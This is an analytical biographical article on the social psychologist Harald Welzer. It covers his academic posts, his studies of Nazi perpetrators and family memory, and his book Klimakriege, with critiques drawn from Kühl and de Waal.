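# Harald Welzer: career and major works, from research on Holocaust perpetrators to FUTURZWEI and the critique of digitalization

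## Welzer's training, academic posts and changes of subject

Harald Welzer (born 27 July 1958) is a German social psychologist and sociologist. He became known for research on how ordinary people came to take part in Nazi crimes (*Täter*, "Perpetrators", 2005) and on how German families remember the Nazi years (*Opa war kein Nazi*, "Grandpa Was No Nazi", 2002). Later books dealt with violence in a warming world (*Klimakriege*, "Climate Wars", 2008) and with digital surveillance (*Die smarte Diktatur*, "The Smart Dictatorship", 2016). He also co-founded and directs FUTURZWEI, a foundation that collects and publicizes examples of sustainable living and business. Welzer maintains that he has been asking one question throughout his career, although its subjects seem unrelated.

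### Degrees and posts

Welzer studied sociology, psychology and literature at the University of Hanover and took all his degrees there. He received his doctorate in 1988 and completed two habilitations, in social psychology in 1993 and in sociology in 2001, according to *Scheiße machen wir nicht!* ("We don't do shit!"), an interview that the psychologist Günter Mey conducted for the *Journal für Psychologie* (Welzer and Mey, 2022). A habilitation is the qualification that German-speaking universities have traditionally expected of future professors. It requires a second large body of research after the doctorate and confers the right to teach a particular subject independently. Welzer's two gave him formal standing in both psychology and sociology.

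In 1993, the year of his first habilitation, Welzer published *Transitionen*, a book on the social psychology of changes in the course of a person's life. By 1996 he was working on the Nazi past. *Zur Sozialpsychologie des NS-Geschichtsbewußtseins* (Montau and Plaß, 1996) reports on a Hanover project he directed on the social psychology of people's awareness of Nazi history. His interest in how people change therefore seems to have come before his research on perpetrators. This fits his later claim that his subjects belong together, though two titles are thin evidence for it.

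According to his EconBiz author page, which draws on German National Library data, Welzer directed the Center for Interdisciplinary Memory Research from 2004 to 2011. The center was part of the Kulturwissenschaftliches Institut (KWI) in Essen, an institute for advanced study in the humanities. During those years he also held a research professorship in social psychology at the private university of Witten/Herdecke. Part of the work in Essen was a collaboration with neuroscientists on autobiographical memory. Welzer recalls that medical journals were wary of papers with social scientists among the authors, that social science journals were unsure how to handle the brain research, and that young researchers working across the two fields had trouble making a career.

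Welzer's turn to climate also began in Essen. re:publica's *Prof. Dr. Harald Welzer*, a speaker biography from a 2015 Berlin conference on digital society, mentions that he led research on parts of the KWI's climate and culture project. *Klimakriege* came out in 2008, but he stayed at the memory center until 2011 and published his last large book on the Second World War that year.

In 2012 Welzer became professor of transformation design at the University of Flensburg. Transformation design is the study of how societies change the way they live and produce, and how people might steer that change. Welzer also directed the university's Norbert Elias Center for Transformation Design & Research. The center was operating by that September, when the sociologist Bernd Sommer took over its department for climate, culture and sustainability, according to Sommer's CV at TU Dortmund University. While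 at Flensburg, Welzer also taught social psychology as a permanent visiting professor at the University of St. Gallen and gave courses at ETH Zurich. By 2016 he also sat on the German federal government's Council for Sustainable Development and on a council on the future of the state of Schleswig-Holstein.

In 2026 he still directs FUTURZWEI, according to DIGITAL X's *Harald Welzer*, a speaker page for a business event on digitalization. He also edits the magazine *taz FUTURZWEI*. The Berlin newspaper taz gave him that title in September 2026 when it ran Welzer's *Essay über patriarchale Gewalt* (2026), which takes up another new subject, ways out of patriarchal violence. filmportal's *Harald Welzer*, a recent biography from the LICHTER film festival in Frankfurt, lists the visiting professorship at St. Gallen. It is unclear whether he still holds the Flensburg professorship. The festival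 biography leaves it out, while Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Harald Welzer*, an undated biography from the Frankfurt book fair, gives it in the present tense. He no longer directs the center at Flensburg. The Norbert Elias Center's *New Professorship in Socio-Ecological Transformation* reports that its director is now Matthias Schmelzer, a historian of economic growth who became a professor at Flensburg in September 2023.

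### Situations and frames of reference

Two ideas from the perpetrator research run through Welzer's later work. One is situational explanation, which holds that what people do depends more on the situation they are in than on the intentions or character they bring to it. To explain why a policeman shot civilians, for example, a historian who takes this view would ask less about hatred or cruelty in the man's earlier life than about what his unit had to do that morning, who was standing next to him, and what would have happened to him if he had stepped aside.

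Welzer traces the idea to Erving Goffman (1922–1982), the Canadian-born sociologist of everyday encounters. Goffman watched how people behaved in hospitals, at parties or on the street, and found that much of what they did followed from the occasion. In *Interaction Ritual* (1967) he put it as "Not, then, men and their moments. Rather moments and their men."

A situation affects people only through how they interpret it. When an office alarm goes off, staff who expect a drill finish their emails, while those who smell smoke run. In *Frame Analysis* (1974), Goffman argued that anyone entering a situation has to work out what is going on, usually without noticing that they are doing so. They do this with ready-made schemes of interpretation, which Goffman called frames. Welzer's concept of the frame of reference (*Referenzrahmen*) extends this idea to whole societies and periods. It means the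 assumptions, norms and expectations through which people in a given time and place interpret a situation and decide what to do.

*Soldaten* ("Soldiers", 2011), which Welzer wrote with the historian Sönke Neitzel, divides the concept into four orders, from the widest to the narrowest:

- the background assumptions of an age, which hardly anyone living in it could put into words
- the norms of a particular society, such as the Third Reich
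- the chain of events in which people find themselves, such as a war
- the habits of perception and the sense of duty that an individual brings along

The last item shows a tension between the two ideas. Situational explanation plays down what people bring with them, but people carry a frame of reference from one situation to the next. Welzer can hold both ideas if frames vary mainly between periods and societies and much less between individuals. People of very different character who share a frame should then act alike, which can be checked. The explanation can also become circular. If the only evidence that soldiers thought shooting prisoners was normal is that they shot prisoners, the frame explains nothing. In each case, researchers need separate evidence of how people saw their situation, such as what they told one another at the time.

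Welzer also names George Herbert Mead and Norbert Elias as sources. Mead (1863–1931), an American philosopher and social psychologist, held that people acquire a self by learning to see themselves through the eyes of others, so that even private judgment has a social origin. Elias (1897–1990), the German sociologist after whom the Flensburg center is named, described individuals as parts of changing networks of mutual dependence. While Goffman studied single encounters, Elias traced how, over centuries, Europeans came to find disgusting or shameful what their ancestors had thought ordinary.

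Welzer's approach is outside mainstream psychology. He and Mey agree that the interactionist tradition, which starts from what goes on between people, has lost out in German psychology departments, and Welzer counts himself among its stragglers. He remarks that journalists take social psychology to be roughly whatever he does, while 90 percent of his colleagues say he has no idea of the subject, "which from their perspective is true". His ideas may be no worse for this, but their appearance in newspapers does not mean that there is a professional consensus behind them.

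### Why the subjects are, for Welzer, the same

Mey asked Welzer how a Holocaust researcher had come to work on sustainability. Welzer replied that his studies of perpetrators had taught him that people's actions depend more on the situation than on the intentions they bring to it. He concluded that people acquire the potential for very different kinds of conduct by growing up and living together, and that historical and social conditions determine which kinds emerge. People therefore act differently in a totalitarian state than in a democracy. This led him to the practical question of which situations someone would have to create so that people can act differently than they have so far.

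His example is Germany between 1930 and 1934. In March 1930 the last Weimar government with a parliamentary majority fell. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and by August 1934 he was also head of state and only one party was legal. Welzer proposes to treat these years as a case of rapid social transformation and to ask what conditions made it possible. This raises the question of whether modern societies could undergo another such change, and whether they could also make changes that are desirable or have become necessary. The case suits situational explanation well because the adult population was largely the same in 1934 as in 1930, and a theory that starts from character has trouble explaining how so many people came to live by different rules within four years.

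This argument only partly supports the unity of the work. The years after 1930 are good evidence that a modern society can change fast, but much weaker evidence that anyone can bring about a chosen change by arranging the right situations, since the Nazi state had means of force and reward that no democratic climate policy has or should want. Research on perpetrators also works backwards from deeds already done, so knowing which circumstances led to violence in 1941 does not tell anyone which circumstances would get people to fly less.

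Welzer acknowledges part of this difficulty in the same interview. He points out that the old conflicts over wages and working hours were between groups of people living at the same time, who could bargain with each other, whereas nobody can bargain with the climate or set the pace of the physical threat. History offers examples of fast social change, he says, but such changes do not happen because scientists have shown them to be necessary. He adds that researchers in his discipline have so far had nothing adequate to say about this. He therefore offers Mey a research program with one example, the change of 1930 to 1934, but does not say which conditions drove that change.

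Another passage fits poorly with the situational view. Welzer rejects the idea that people vote for the AfD, Germany's far-right party, in protest or because they have been misled. He holds that they are making a serious political decision because the party offers them a community, and that they stand behind its ideology and know what they are doing. The offer of community is part of the situation, but standing behind an ideology is much closer to the kind of intention that situational explanation treats as secondary. The two can be reconciled, since the theory only says that situations count for more. Still, the passage suggests that Welzer applies it less strictly to the present than to the past.

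Welzer gave this account in a September 2021 interview, more than a decade after he changed subject, and both men revised the transcript before it went to print. He says it took him quite a long time to notice that his topics were essentially the same. He saw this common thread in retrospect, so it is unclear how far it guided him when he first wrote about climate.

### Scientific books and non-fiction

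Welzer told Mey that *Soldaten* was his last scientific book. He calls the non-fiction he wrote afterwards a qualified aid to understanding everyday life, and would "never" claim that it is scientific. Three of these later books come up in the interview: *Selbst denken* ("Thinking for Yourself", 2013), *Alles könnte anders sein* ("Everything Could Be Different", 2019) and *Nachruf auf mich selbst* ("Obituary for Myself", 2021). *Die smarte Diktatur* is not among them, but it dates from 2016 and so also belongs to this later group.

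This reflects Welzer's strict view of what research is for. He describes himself as a classical Weberian, after the sociologist Max Weber, who wanted scholars to keep their value judgments out of their findings. In a German dispute of the 2010s, Uwe Schneidewind, an advocate of "transformative science", argued that anyone who studies social transformation must also take part in it. Peter Strohschneider, then president of the German Research Foundation, replied that this would put the empirical work at risk. Welzer accordingly sides with Strohschneider. He argues that a social scientist who wants to understand a phenomenon cannot intervene in it, and that mixing the roles of researcher and activist damages both. He also criticizes transdisciplinary research, in which scholars work with people from outside science, as vague, though the Norbert Elias Center now lists it among its methods. Welzer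 kept the two roles apart by giving up writing scientific books once he had a foundation to run.

His distinction determines how one should judge the works. Readers of a scientific book can ask where the material came from, how the researchers selected and interpreted it, and whether someone else could reach another conclusion from it. It would be unfair to fault *Selbst denken* for having no sample. But the later books are still open to scrutiny, because they make factual claims, which are right or wrong, and argue from causes to effects. Welzer also expects public writing to offer more than opinion. He told Mey that a social scientist who addresses the public must have more to say about society than a plumber does. That additional insight has to come from research, either his own earlier work or somebody else's, so readers may ask each time which research it is and whether it supports claims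 about the new subject.

*Klimakriege* does not clearly belong to either group. Welzer wrote it before *Soldaten*, while he was running a research center, so his remark about the later books does not cover it. He also does not say in the interview that it counts as science.

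## Studies of Nazi perpetrators and family memory

Welzer's research on the Nazi years draws on family interviews, on statements by men under investigation for mass murder, and on conversations that Allied intelligence secretly recorded during the war. The speakers in each source had different listeners and different reasons for talking, which limits what the material can show.

### Family conversations

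*Opa war kein Nazi*, which Welzer wrote with Sabine Moller and Karoline Tschuggnall, is about what ordinary Germans remember of the Nazi period, how they talk about it at home, and what reaches their children and grandchildren. *Le passé dans la conversation intergénérationnelle* (Welzer, Moller and Tschuggnall 2002), a French translation of two of the book's chapters, describes the method. The researchers found families by word of mouth, approached about 150 and interviewed 43, then excluded three because of technical problems, leaving 40. Interviewers spoke with members of three generations separately and also brought each family together. They asked the oldest about events they particularly remembered, and the younger ones what their parents or grandparents had told them. The family conversation began with a ten-minute montage of amateur films from the 1930s and 1940s.

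The study produced 40 family conversations and 142 individual interviews, containing 2,535 stories. The researchers first interpreted the transcripts of three contrasting families closely, then drew up categories and coded all the material with a computer program. Their model was the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. They examined what people said and how their listeners understood it, and did not consider what speakers might be repressing.

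In their account, Germans have two stores of knowledge about the Nazi years, which families have to reconcile: an "encyclopedia" of the crimes, drawn from school, books and films, and an "album" of heroism, hardship and suffering, drawn from family stories, letters and photographs. Simone Seiler (a pseudonym), aged twelve, had learned about the gas chambers and could roughly recite Nazi election results. Her grandfather, who had attended a Nazi elite school and served in the Waffen-SS, had told her that people had to put out their lights during air raids, and that Jews could not go out after six in the evening and had to stay the night with friends if necessary. Her version makes a curfew against a persecuted minority sound like a nuisance.

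The album is part of communicative memory, a term the researchers take from the Egyptologist Jan Assmann for the memory of the past that living people pass on in everyday talk. It reaches back about 80 years, or three to four generations. Assmann contrasts it with cultural memory, which texts, rituals and monuments preserve. The 80-year span moves forward with the present, so the Nazi period is now at its edge, and few families can still have the kind of conversations that Welzer's team recorded.

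The book's best-known finding is cumulative heroization, the tendency of family stories to make grandparents look better with each generation that retells them. In one example, people refused after the war to help displaced persons, foreigners the war had left stranded in Germany. In the grandchildren's version, the same people hid Jews during the war, when helping was dangerous.

The researchers attribute such changes to gaps in the original stories. Grandparents often leave out who did what, where and why, and their listeners fill in the rest from films, general knowledge and their own sense of what is plausible. An unidentified figure becomes "the captain", and some children become children "who were saved". Loyalty limits how listeners fill the gaps, because they need the grandparent to remain a good person and the Nazis to be other people. Knowing about the regime's crimes may even increase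 this pressure, since it gives a grandchild more reason to keep a grandfather out of them.

Listeners can also fail to take in what they hear. Two of the older interviewees spoke openly of killings they had committed, yet the individual interviews with their children and grandchildren contain no trace of this. Relatives almost never asked what the speaker had been doing at an execution or why the victims had been shot. In the German text, excerpted for schools in *Familiengedächtnis, Nationalsozialismus und Holocaust*, Welzer and his co-authors observe the same deference in their interviewers. Someone who was there seems to have an authority that makes critical questions feel improper. The family study thus fits situational explanation quite well, because people who would walk out on such a story elsewhere sit through it at a family gathering.

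It is harder to establish how often heroization occurred. *Wie sich heute Menschen an den Nationalsozialismus erinnern*, a teaching sheet from the trade union education body DGB-Bildungswerk Thüringen, reports that stories about victims or heroes made up two thirds of the recorded family conversations. Cumulative heroization requires a younger person's version to be more flattering than the older one, so this measure is too broad because it includes what grandparents said about their own suffering and courage.

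The sheet also reports that children and grandchildren believed 26 percent of their relatives had helped persecuted people, 13 percent had been active in the resistance, 3 percent had been anti-Jewish and 1 percent had taken part in crimes. It credits the polling company Emnid with all the data, including the family interviews, although the book describes families recruited by word of mouth. The percentages therefore probably come from a separate survey. They suggest that the flattering picture extended well beyond 40 families, but a poll taken at one moment cannot show that the stories became more flattering as people passed them on.

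Welzer, Moller and Tschuggnall acknowledge that their sample was small and selective. They avoided families with known major perpetrators, most refusals came from the middle generation, and only families willing to discuss the Nazi past took part. They also collected all versions of a story within a few years. A granddaughter whose account is kinder than her grandfather's may have softened it, or may be repeating a kinder version he told her long before the interviews. Older Germans had been making excuses for decades. Saul Padover, an American officer who questioned Germans in 1944 and 1945, met very few who regarded themselves as supporters of the regime, and the researchers were struck by how little the excuses had changed since.

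Documents can still contradict a family's version of its past. After their great-grandfather died, the Meiers discovered that he had left a chronicle and that he had not been the man they remembered. His grandchildren found this harder to accept than his children did.

### From exclusion to killing

The background to *Täter* is a dispute over Reserve Police Battalion 101. Its roughly 500 men came from Hamburg, and many were fathers who had worked as dockers, barbers, craftsmen or merchants. In the essay *Sinn, Mord und Moral* ("Meaning, Murder and Morality", 2001), published four years before the book, Welzer writes that they murdered about 38,000 people and deported 45,000 to the Treblinka extermination camp. Most of the men had grown up before the Nazis took power. About a quarter belonged to the party, a higher share than in the general population. Investigators later took 210 statements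 from members of the unit, an unusually large body of testimony.

The American historian Christopher Browning called these policemen "ordinary men" in 1992 and explained their conduct by a combination of circumstances, giving much weight to authority and the pressure to conform. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen answered in 1996 that they were ordinary Germans. He argued that German culture had long contained an antisemitism aimed at annihilating Jews, and that the policemen therefore thought the killing was right. In *Ganz normale Organisationen* ("Quite Ordinary Organizations"), the Bielefeld sociologist Stefan Kühl (2014) reports that most historians found Goldhagen's single-cause explanation too weak, although his book was a huge public success. Kühl thinks the one-sided outcome of this debate spared Browning the scrutiny he should have had.

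In July 1942, before the battalion's first mass shooting, its commander, Major Trapp, tearfully told the men what they had to do and offered to excuse those who did not want to take part. Only 10 or 12 stepped forward, which any explanation has to address. Browning argued that Trapp, though a weak authority himself, represented a strong one, the Nazi state. Welzer doubts that a distant regime had much influence on the men at that moment, particularly when the officer in front of them had just offered a way out. He thinks Trapp's weakness made them more willing to kill, because they liked their commander, saw him suffer under the order, and did not want to desert him.

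The men also had no experience of what was coming and had to work out what the situation required. As nearly everyone stayed in line, each man's inaction confirmed to the others that staying was right. Whoever stepped out left the dirty work to his comrades and risked isolation in a group he had to live with indefinitely. Welzer concludes that killing seemed to make more sense to the men than refusing did. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent refused sooner or later, and Welzer remarks that one almost begins to wonder why even that many did. He rightly calls this reconstruction a thought experiment, since it shows how participation could have seemed reasonable but doesn't prove that the men thought this way.

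*Täter* places the mass shootings at the end of a process that started in 1933. *Opa, du warst ja doch dabei*, a review in the weekly *Jungle World* (Dückers, 2005), gives everyday examples from the book: the manager of an allotment colony turned Jews away from the gardens, and a sports official shut them out of the club. Through many such acts, most Germans came to accept that Jews were a "problem" in need of a "solution". Welzer describes a National Socialist morality in which excluding Jews looked like a civic duty. He uses the term "particular rationality" for the way people who shared its premises could act consistently and conscientiously while doing something monstrous. For example, men who had just shot children could get indignant at a colleague who left the execution site in a mess.

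Group pressure then influenced men who already shared these premises. Their orders left them to decide who counted as a "partisan" or a "looter", and they applied both terms broadly. Barbara Ross, in a summary of the book in the German parliament's web archive, reports Welzer's conjecture that tighter rules would have had less terrible consequences, because ambitious men would have had fewer opportunities to distinguish themselves. Within months the killers were treating murder as a trade, with shifts, meals, rest periods and discussions of which weapon to use, where to aim and how to stack the bodies.

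Dividing the labor made this easier, since a man who cordoned off a field could do his task well or badly without thinking about its purpose. In the essay, Welzer illustrates the attitude with a relative in the German border police who escorted rejected asylum seekers, mostly Kurds, on flights to Istanbul. Asked who these people were, he answered, "Turks, I suppose." The anecdote shows how a person can lose interest in the people his job affects. Such indifference is still very far from taking part in a mass shooting, which the argument could explain only by including the years of exclusion and the altered morality.

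Welzer supports his claim that the killers were normal with psychological tests of war criminals, which found few differences from the general population, except in Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy. These tests are only indirect evidence about the policemen who carried out mass shootings. Welzer also points out that there is no known case of a man being sent to a concentration camp for refusing to shoot, though many defendants later said they had feared this.

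The argument also draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which ordinary people gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because a scientist told them to. Welzer had warned in his essay that a laboratory situation, unlike a battalion, has no social history. Lotto-Kusche (2014) repeats this objection against Welzer and Dana Giesecke in *D. Giesecke u.a.: Das Menschenmögliche*, a review of their later book, citing the historians Hans-Walter Schmuhl and Thomas Sandkühler. The experiments show that cruelty does not require a cruel personality, but they cannot explain why the victims were Jews.

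### Franz Stangl's decency

Franz Stangl (1908–1971) commanded the Sobibor extermination camp in 1942 and then Treblinka until August 1943. He gave long interviews to the journalist Gitta Sereny in 1971, and Welzer uses them to examine how a man responsible for about a million deaths could think of himself as decent.

Stangl told Sereny about a Jew newly arrived at Treblinka who complained that a Lithuanian guard had taken his watch in exchange for water and never brought the water. Stangl investigated at once, though the culprit might be an officer, because he did not tolerate theft. Welzer notes that the complainant was probably dead before the inquiry ended. When Sereny asked what had become of him, Stangl said he did not know.

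He also told her, as evidence of his humanity, about Blau, a prisoner whom he had made a cook. Blau's eighty-year-old father arrived on a transport one morning. Stangl said that saving him was impossible, but he let Blau give his father a meal and take him to the so-called infirmary, where guards shot people, instead of to the gas chamber. Blau thanked Stangl in tears.

An accusation about sausages upset Stangl more than anything else at his trial. A survivor who had been 14 in Sobibor testified that Stangl had brought him some every Friday evening for the Sabbath, which looked like a cruel joke involving pork. Stangl protested that he had liked the boy. He never showed comparable distress about having run two extermination camps. He had learned at police school that a crime requires free will, and he reasoned that he had had none in the killings. His conscience therefore covered only matters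 he could decide himself, such as watches and food.

Sereny thought that Stangl felt a guilt too great to admit and shifted it onto something small. Welzer thinks Stangl felt little or no guilt, and that behaving correctly toward individuals preserved his good opinion of himself, which enabled him to carry on. On this reading, morality helped to produce the readiness to murder. The idea is disturbing and plausible, but the interviews cannot show which account is right, because Stangl would have become angry about the sausages whether he was displacing guilt or felt none. Heinrich Himmler's speech to SS leaders in October 1943, in which he praised them for having remained "decent" among the corpses, is better evidence that this moral code existed at the time and was not merely an excuse invented later.

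Stangl met the arriving transports in a white riding suit, and Welzer infers from this that Stangl had a sense of superiority before the camps could corrupt him. This inference fits poorly with a situational explanation because it appeals to Stangl's character, or at least to something he brought with him.

The statements that *Täter* relies on have a similar weakness. According to Ross, Welzer found no guilt in them and rejected the idea that the killers had repressed it, since nobody can repress what he never felt. But these men were talking to investigators, and under German law racial hatred was among the base motives that could make a killing murder. A suspect was safer speaking of orders and comrades than admitting that he hated Jews, so the records are biased toward the explanation Welzer prefers. Lotto-Kusche recalls that a reviewer in 2006 also criticized the book for leaving out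 research on the concentration camps, where guards worked under quite different conditions from the shooting units.

### Soldiers who did not know they had an audience

Welzer came to regard such sources as very problematic. His prologue to *Soldaten* (Neitzel and Welzer 2011) lists the problems with investigation files, letters from the front and memoirs. The people writing or speaking in them were addressing a prosecutor, a wife or the public, and those who spoke after 1945 knew how the war had ended.

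In 2001 Sönke Neitzel found about 800 pages of transcribed conversations among German prisoners, mostly submariners, in the British National Archives. These pages came from September 1943 alone. The British had bugged thousands of German prisoners and several hundred Italians throughout the war. They released the transcripts in 1996, but for years nobody saw their importance. Neitzel then found a similar collection in Washington, which he puts at 100,000 pages, twice the size of the British one. That would make about 150,000 pages altogether, though Welzer has also spoken of more than 200,000. The research group digitized all of the British material and much of the American, and analyzed it with content-analysis software.

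The prisoners talked about killing much as other men talk about work or travel. While praising the cinemas and beach cafés of Taganrog, a Luftwaffe man mentioned in passing that he and others had pulled female forced laborers into a car and raped them. A sergeant named Schmid described how German soldiers made two fifteen-year-old Russian boys dig their own graves and shot one of them. The other boy had to push the body in before his own execution, and smiled as he did it. The boy's fanaticism, or idealism, impressed Schmid. Listeners hardly ever objected to such stories.

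The transcripts supply separate evidence of the soldiers' frame of reference because they show what the men expected one another to find normal. Some prisoners boasted of crimes that Neitzel and Welzer could show were invented or exaggerated, and one way to impress was to claim to have sunk a ship carrying children. Such a boast is quite good evidence of what earned respect, even though it is worthless as evidence of a sinking.

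The material is biased, however, because the British recorded the passages that most interested them, and they were interested in the war. The collection also includes only soldiers who survived and were captured by the Allies. Men living together in a camp have reason to keep conversation friendly, so a listener's silence need not mean approval. The most serious gap for a situational explanation is the lack of information about personality. Neitzel and Welzer concede that they know too little about the individual men to explain why one liked killing and another found it repugnant, so they analyze the frames of the Third Reich and of the war. This is a sensible use of the source, but *Soldaten* therefore cannot compare the influence of situation with that of character.

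### Ideology and organization

Goldhagen's objection to Browning, that an approach stressing comrades and circumstances may underrate antisemitism, applies to Welzer as well. Neitzel and Welzer answer it directly in *Soldaten*, writing that most of the recorded soldiers had little interest in ideology and fought because fighting was their job. Many were antisemites, but Neitzel and Welzer deny that this had anything to do with their willingness to kill. Some who hated Jews were outraged by the shootings, while some declared opponents of the Nazis approved of the regime's anti-Jewish policy. They argue that people act as they believe others expect them to, and that those expectations come mostly from their groups and concrete tasks. A theory that starts from ideology would also have to explain how a worldview turns into a particular man's perceptions and decisions.

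These cases show that hatred was not enough to make someone approve of murder, but antisemites may still have been more likely than others to shoot. Testing that would require comparing individuals, and the transcripts contain too little information to do so. The small amount of political talk is also ambiguous. According to the authors' own theory, people rarely put their deepest assumptions into words, so soldiers may have said little about the inferiority of Jews because none of them doubted it.

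*Täter* is stronger on this point because it starts with the shared antisemitic belief that Jews were a problem. Welzer has in effect moved antisemitism from the individual's motives to the frame through which everyone saw the situation. Antisemitism can then explain why the victims were Jews without having to be an intense hatred. But this makes the contrast between frame and ideology much smaller than *Soldaten* suggests.

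Kühl thinks both sides of the original dispute made mistakes. Goldhagen assumed that the men's motives matched their organization's purpose, so a police force that exterminated Jews must have consisted of people who wanted them exterminated. Browning listed many factors without explaining how they fit together. Kühl argues that organizations can get members to do things for very different reasons. In the battalion, these included conviction, coercion, comradeship and money, and the killing went ahead regardless of each man's motive.

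The charge against Browning also bears on Welzer, whose thought experiment piles up considerations too: loyalty, fear of isolation, the war, a harsh upbringing. Welzer would presumably reply that "sense" connects them, because each man had to interpret his situation before any of them could affect him. *Soldaten* had already moved partly toward Kühl's position by stressing units and tasks. Still, Kühl's explanation requires fewer assumptions, because it works both for men who may have found the killing meaningful and for those who just went along.

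It also better explains the non-German helpers, whom Kühl cites as evidence against Goldhagen. The Ukrainians, Latvians and Lithuanians in the auxiliary units had not been part of German garden colonies and sports clubs in the years after 1933. Many may have had their own antisemitism, but the change in German morality that *Täter* begins with cannot explain why they took part.

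## Climate conflict and the FUTURZWEI foundation

In *Klimakriege* (2008), published three years after *Täter*, Welzer asks how people might come to accept killing in a world where land and water run short. Polity published the English edition, *Climate Wars*, in 2012. Welzer traces the book to an article for the weekly *Die Zeit*, in which he urged his colleagues to think about the refugees that a warming climate would produce and argued that the study of genocide shows how quickly attempts to solve a social problem can turn deadly.

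### The argument of *Klimakriege*

Welzer starts from the injustice that climate change does most harm in the poorest regions, which did least to cause it and whose governments are often too weak to help. When pastures dry out or wells fail, people who depend on the same land fight over it or leave. The fighting drives out still more people, until nobody can tell war refugees from environmental refugees. Richer countries do not want to take them in, so they tighten their borders and leave much of the rough work of keeping refugees out to private security companies or to agencies in poorer, dependent countries. Citizens of the richer countries see little of this and get used to what they do see.

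Welzer calls the link between climate and violence direct in some wars, such as Sudan's. In many others, he expects climate to act through inequality and living conditions. He does not predict particular wars, since nobody can know which flood will set off which outbreak of violence. Instead, he looks at how violence arose in the past to gauge what is coming.

In *Klimakriege*, Welzer draws on his perpetrator research to argue that a drought leads to violence only if people interpret it, or one another, as a threat. According to Fisher's *Book Review* (2012) for the London School of Economics, Welzer finds that people in Nazi Germany, Rwanda, Vietnam and Yugoslavia divided the world into "us" and "them" and killed in the belief that they were in danger. He expects some societies to see refugees as a problem to be solved by force, much as the Germans in *Täter* came to see Jews. The division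 of labor described in the perpetrator research also recurs, because when a government pays others to stop migrants far from its territory, its own officials don't see the result.

The book opens with the wreck of the *Eduard Bohlen*, a steamer that carried prisoners to forced labor during Germany's colonial war in South-West Africa. In that war General Lothar von Trotha forced the Herero into the Omaheke desert, held the watering places and let them die of thirst. Welzer concludes that people under pressure to get results invent new methods of violence and repeat the ones that work. The example also shows that scarcity can have political causes unrelated to the weather, such as an army's control of wells.

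The last step depends on shifting baselines, the gradual change in what people regard as normal. People do not notice this change because their standards shift with their surroundings. The marine biologist Daniel Pauly introduced the term in 1995 to describe researchers who took the fish stocks of their own early careers as the natural state. Welzer's standard example is a study of fishers in the Gulf of California. According to the Kulturwissenschaftliches Institut Essen's *KWI-Bericht 2010/2011*, older fishers knew that stocks had fallen and fishing grounds had vanished, while younger ones had no idea. An article on the book in Jungle World applies the concept to Europe's borders. A few years earlier, hardly anyone would have thought it possible that European forces would patrol off West Africa while thousands of people drowned on their way north.

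The young fishers had never seen the fuller nets, so expectations could fall as one generation replaced another, without any individual's standard changing. In Germany after 1933, by contrast, the same adults came to accept things they would earlier have rejected. The fishers support the modest claim that people measure decline against their own youth. But the argument of *Klimakriege* depends on the claim that people who remember a more humane practice will stop missing it, and the German case is much better evidence for that.

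Baselines can also move toward restraint. In 1907 historians of the German General Staff boasted in print of the annihilation of the Herero. Welzer remarks that since the Holocaust nobody can speak of such a thing with pride. The concept is therefore better at explaining why people overlook a change than at predicting its direction.

### Darfur

Welzer's main case is the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, which he regards as the first climate war. In a passage that the nature magazine Audubon reprinted, he describes a conflict at least seventy years old between settled farmers, called "Africans", and nomadic herders, called "Arabs". In the drought of 1984 the farmers tried to save their poor harvests by closing their fields to the herders, whose own pastures had dried up. This blocked the traditional routes south, and the herders began to fight their way through. Farmers there had always burned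 off wild grass, but it was now the last fodder for the herders' animals, so the herders also attacked farmers who were burning it.

He adds that rainfall in many parts of Darfur fell by more than a third for a decade while the population grew by 2.6 percent a year. Conciliation meetings with government support had once settled disputes over land and water, but after General Omar al-Bashir's coup in 1989, government-backed militias increasingly intervened instead. Open war began in 2003, when rebels attacked the airport at El Fasher. The government bombed villages and sent in the Janjaweed, a militia recruited largely from Arab herders. Welzer puts the death toll at the time of his writing at between 200,000 and 500,000.

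Two parts of this account come directly from his earlier work. He stresses that the Janjaweed were organized, armed groups that did not kill spontaneously out of hatred. He also argues that the participants mistook the conflict for an ethnic one because they saw raids and murders by the other side, although its origins were ecological. Once fighting had become a business in weapons, hostages and aid, many of those involved no longer wanted it to end.

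Alex de Waal, who researched famine in Darfur in the 1980s, had already disputed this reading in 2007. His essay *Is Climate Change the Culprit for Darfur?*, published by African Arguments, responds to UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon, who had named climate change as an underlying cause, but its objections apply equally to Welzer. De Waal accepts that drought impoverished herders, pushed people south and created disputes over land, but he denies that this accounts for the war. The first southward migration took place more than thirty years before he wrote, and the disputes it caused stayed largely peaceful for a long time. Rainfall records fit this objection, since Darfur's lasting drop in rainfall came around 1971, with no further downward trend in the thirty years before the war.

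De Waal argues that the state turned quarrels into massacres. It abolished the local system of chiefs and tribal courts in 1971 without a workable replacement. It then responded to each crisis by backing militias, while automatic weapons came in from Libya and Chad. Armed herders from Chad, who arrived for political reasons, directly caused the wars of 1987–89 and 1994–98. De Waal also considers it unproven that man-made warming caused the drought of the 1980s, a link that the term "climate war" presupposes.

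Welzer and de Waal agree on many of the facts, including the damage the militias did. They differ over what counts as the cause, and de Waal has the better case. Many places have droughts without massacres, and Darfur had its worst drought almost two decades before its worst war. De Waal's explanation also fits Welzer's situational theory of violence better than Welzer's own explanation does. Failed rains help explain why a Janjaweed recruit was poor enough to join, but a situational explanation would focus on what he faced on the day of a raid: a commander, a weapon, the prospect of loot and a government that would not punish him.

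### How much climate explains

Researchers have since tested parts of Welzer's causal chain statistically. According to Koubi's *Climate and Conflict* (2025), researchers still disagree about whether climate change causes conflict directly or acts as a "threat multiplier", raising the risk of conflict by harming economies and harvests and by spurring migration.

The strongest support for Welzer comes from economists. In *Climate change and conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel summarize a meta-analysis of 80 studies and estimate that the warming expected by 2050 will increase conflict between groups by 4.9 to 9.8 percent if societies do not adapt in new ways. In the slides *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) estimate that conflict between groups rises by about 5 percent when temperatures are one standard deviation above normal, roughly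 an ordinary swing for the place. The same researchers' 2013 estimate was twice as high.

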